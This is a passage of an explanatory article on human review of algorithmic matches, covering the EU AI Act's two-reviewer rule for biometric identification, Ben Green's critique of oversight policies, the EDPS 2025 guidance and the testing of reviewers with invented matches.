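Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether people are who they claim to be, as at a passport gate.

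The benefit depends on the two reviewers checking each match "separately". The reviewer in the opening example passes 30% of false flags and 95% of true ones. Suppose a second reviewer has the same rates.

| | False matches confirmed, out of 1,000 | True matches confirmed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 300 | 95 |
| Two reviewers whose errors are unrelated | 90 | 90 |
| Two reviewers, the second always agreeing with the first | 300 | 95 |

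In practice the result would probably fall between the last two rows. Two reviewers who never speak to each other may still make the same mistake, because both see the same blurred image and know that the software flagged it as a match.

The rule also has a large exception. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where two checks are deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so much of the rule's value depends on how often governments use the exception.

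None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The delay doesn't affect the duty to review passenger matches, because that duty comes from the 2016 directive.

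### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks such rules can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 of these policies and made two connected criticisms.

One criticism is that people can't do what the policies ask. They defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and are poor at telling which is which. A legal duty to exercise "meaningful" judgement doesn't give them that ability. The other criticism is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. A government can answer complaints about an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker rather than the managers who bought the software or the company that built it.

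Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify doing so and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The passenger figures are evidence against the first criticism in its broadest form, since people who reject four matches in five are not simply deferring. Discarding a match because it lacks a date of birth may also do real good, because it spares the passenger police attention based on little more than a name. But Green is mainly concerned with predictions, such as risk scores for families or defendants, which are closer to criteria matches. The Commission's figures combine both kinds of match, so they can't show how well reviewers judge criteria matches, which are harder to assess.

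The second criticism fits the passenger judgment well. The judges accepted a system with a very high error rate largely because a person would check the results, but they had no evidence of how accurately people did so. But they also restricted the system itself, by limiting the databases it may search and excluding self-learning software. Even so, under Green's proposal governments would have had to test the reviewers before screening everyone who flies into or out of the EU.

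### What effective oversight would need

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, partly answers Green. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. The conditions are general but can be applied to the passenger units.

| Condition | How passenger units measure up |
|---|---|
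| Reviewers can intervene | Yes, they can discard a match before police receive it |
| They have the information they need | Often not, especially on flights within the EU, where dates of birth are usually missing |
| They have real authority to disagree | In law, yes, though an officer who discards a match with a wanted person may feel they are neglecting a duty |
| Their intentions fit the role | Unknown, and staff seconded from the police may worry more about missing a suspect than about troubling a traveller |

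A formal duty to review can exist without the last two conditions. Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and benefit records to recover supposed overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices. Many issued them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also tended to favour their employer's interests.

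Because of such failures, the Supervisor advises organisations to give reviewers enough time, train them on cases the system got wrong, and protect them from punishment when they override it. It also recommends that reviewers record their own view before seeing the software's output, where time allows, and that outside auditors check how often reviewers agree with the system and whether they have the time and information to disagree.

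Explanations need more caution. In an experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their choices became less accurate when wrong recommendations came with easily understood explanations. A passenger unit that displayed "cash ticket, unusual route" beside each match might have the same problem, because the explanation is true but doesn't show that the passenger has done anything wrong.

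The Supervisor largely agrees with Green about legitimacy. Its guidance warns that relying on reviewers as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and it recommends public evaluation and approval of a system before an organisation starts using it. The Supervisor also argues that governments should ban systems that violate fundamental rights instead of expecting reviewers to correct them. It differs from Green mainly in emphasis. Green wants proof that oversight works before anyone depends on it, while most of the guidance is about how to improve oversight.

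Airports already use a method that could provide some of this proof. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images of luggage that security staff check, then immediately shows them whether they caught each one. The Supervisor recommends it to keep people alert. Passenger units could adapt it by mixing invented matches, with known answers, into the reviewers' ordinary work and removing them before anything reached the police.

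Suppose two units each receive 100 invented matches, 20 of them genuine and 80 false.

| | Genuine matches passed on | False matches passed on | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 18 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 80% |
| Unit B | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% |

Both units discard about the same share of matches as the real reviewers did in 2019. Unit A's reviewers are excellent, while Unit B's do no better than chance.
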